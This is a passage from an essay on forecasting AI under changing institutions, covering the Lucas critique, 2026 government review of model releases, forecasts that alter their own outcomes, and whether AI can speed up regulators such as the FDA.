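When AI capability changes an institution, forecasters may no longer be able to use even good data from before the change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained that people's behaviour depends on the rules they expect, so a pattern that held under one policy may fail under another. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and adjust their wages and prices, and the relationship would no longer hold.

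AI forecasts depend on several patterns of this kind. Until 2026, an American lab could usually release a model when it thought the model was ready, so a forecaster could estimate the usual gap between the end of training and public release. Under the June order, the government gets 30 days of access before trusted partners receive the model. The public may have to wait until those partners have had access too, so the total delay could be longer than the month most news reports mention.

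Delayed releases would also affect trend lines based on public models. A constant delay of two months would move every point on the chart two months later but leave the doubling time unchanged. If the delay grew with each model, progress would appear to slow even if the labs were advancing at the same rate. Companies might also try to keep a model's hacking scores just below the level at which the NSA would review it, which would slow the benchmark trend for reasons unrelated to technical difficulty. The threshold is classified, so outsiders would find this hard to detect.

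Institutional predictors can fail too. Someone who judged American oversight by the staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would now be watching the wrong agency, because the order gives the central decision to the NSA. The new rules are also harder to observe than the old ones. The administration finished its framework in early August without publishing it, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who could see it.

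Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, which change less than their behaviour does. For AI, that would mean starting from the facts that, for example, labs need revenue, governments want their own defenders to get the best hacking tools first, and Commerce can send a letter in a day. Such a model would have supported a forecast that trusted partners would get early access under almost any president, but it would have helped much less with the 18 days.

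### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can itself change behaviour. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that chip companies planned around, which helped keep it true. AI trend lines may work similarly, since investors pay for larger data centres partly because they expect from the trends that larger models will be better. A warning can instead lead people to prevent the harm it describes. If Anthropic's partners fix the flaws that Mythos finds before attackers can use them, a forecast of widespread attacks will look alarmist even if it was accurate at the time.

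In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it. Let p be the published chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the coming year, and suppose that the true chance after people react is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

With no forecast, the chance is 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, people take precautions and the chance falls to 30%, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the chance falls to 40% and the forecast is right. The proof requires the reaction to change smoothly with the forecast. If governments instead ignore any figure below 50%, leaving the chance at 60%, but respond to any higher figure by cutting the chance to 10%, no published number can be right. Governments that do little until something frightens them are closer to this case.

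Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* aims to help prevent the disaster it describes, but there is no good evidence of how much it influenced policy, so it would be wrong to excuse its errors by saying that it changed the outcome. Institutional forecasts can also affect what they predict. If analysts confidently predict that a deadline will slip, companies may stop preparing for it, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for postponement.

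Forecasters can limit the damage by sealing some predictions until the date has passed. This keeps the predictions from influencing events, but also from serving as warnings, so it suits research better than public advice. Forecasters can also publish two probabilities for an event, one if the government adds a new restriction and one if it doesn't. Only the probability whose condition is met can be scored, but over many events researchers could check both kinds.

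### Could AI speed up the institutions?

Institutional forecasts of deployment rely on the fact that regulators and courts are slow. AI can read applications, compare test results and draft decisions, so it might shorten the delay that makes these forecasts useful. How much it could do so depends on what takes the time. If a share w of a process is work that AI makes s times faster, the whole process takes

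1 − w + w/s

of its former length. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to approve a product and spends a quarter of that time reading and drafting. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster, approval takes 18.6 months. Even infinitely fast reading could not bring it below 18. The rest might be clinical trials, comment periods, hearings, or waiting for a company to answer questions.

Legislators could shorten some of those periods, but many exist to let people object, and AI would also help objectors write more and longer submissions. AI could perhaps do more to speed up work on the unfinished technical standards that the EU's rules depend on, because drafting them takes a lot of expert work. The companies and governments involved would still have to agree on the text.

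The fastest intervention of 2026 was quick without depending on AI, because the Commerce Department chose a procedure with no comment period. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models within hours. The courts were slower. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. To predict how long a government will take, a forecaster should therefore first find out which procedures the government is allowed to skip.

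The US Food and Drug Administration offers an early test of whether AI shortens the ordinary route. In June 2025 it gave its staff a language model called Elsa to help with reviews. For medical devices, the agency already reports how many days an application spends with its reviewers and how many with the company. If AI is removing the lag, the days with reviewers should fall faster than the days with the company. However, the agency also cut thousands of jobs in 2025, which could hide the effect.
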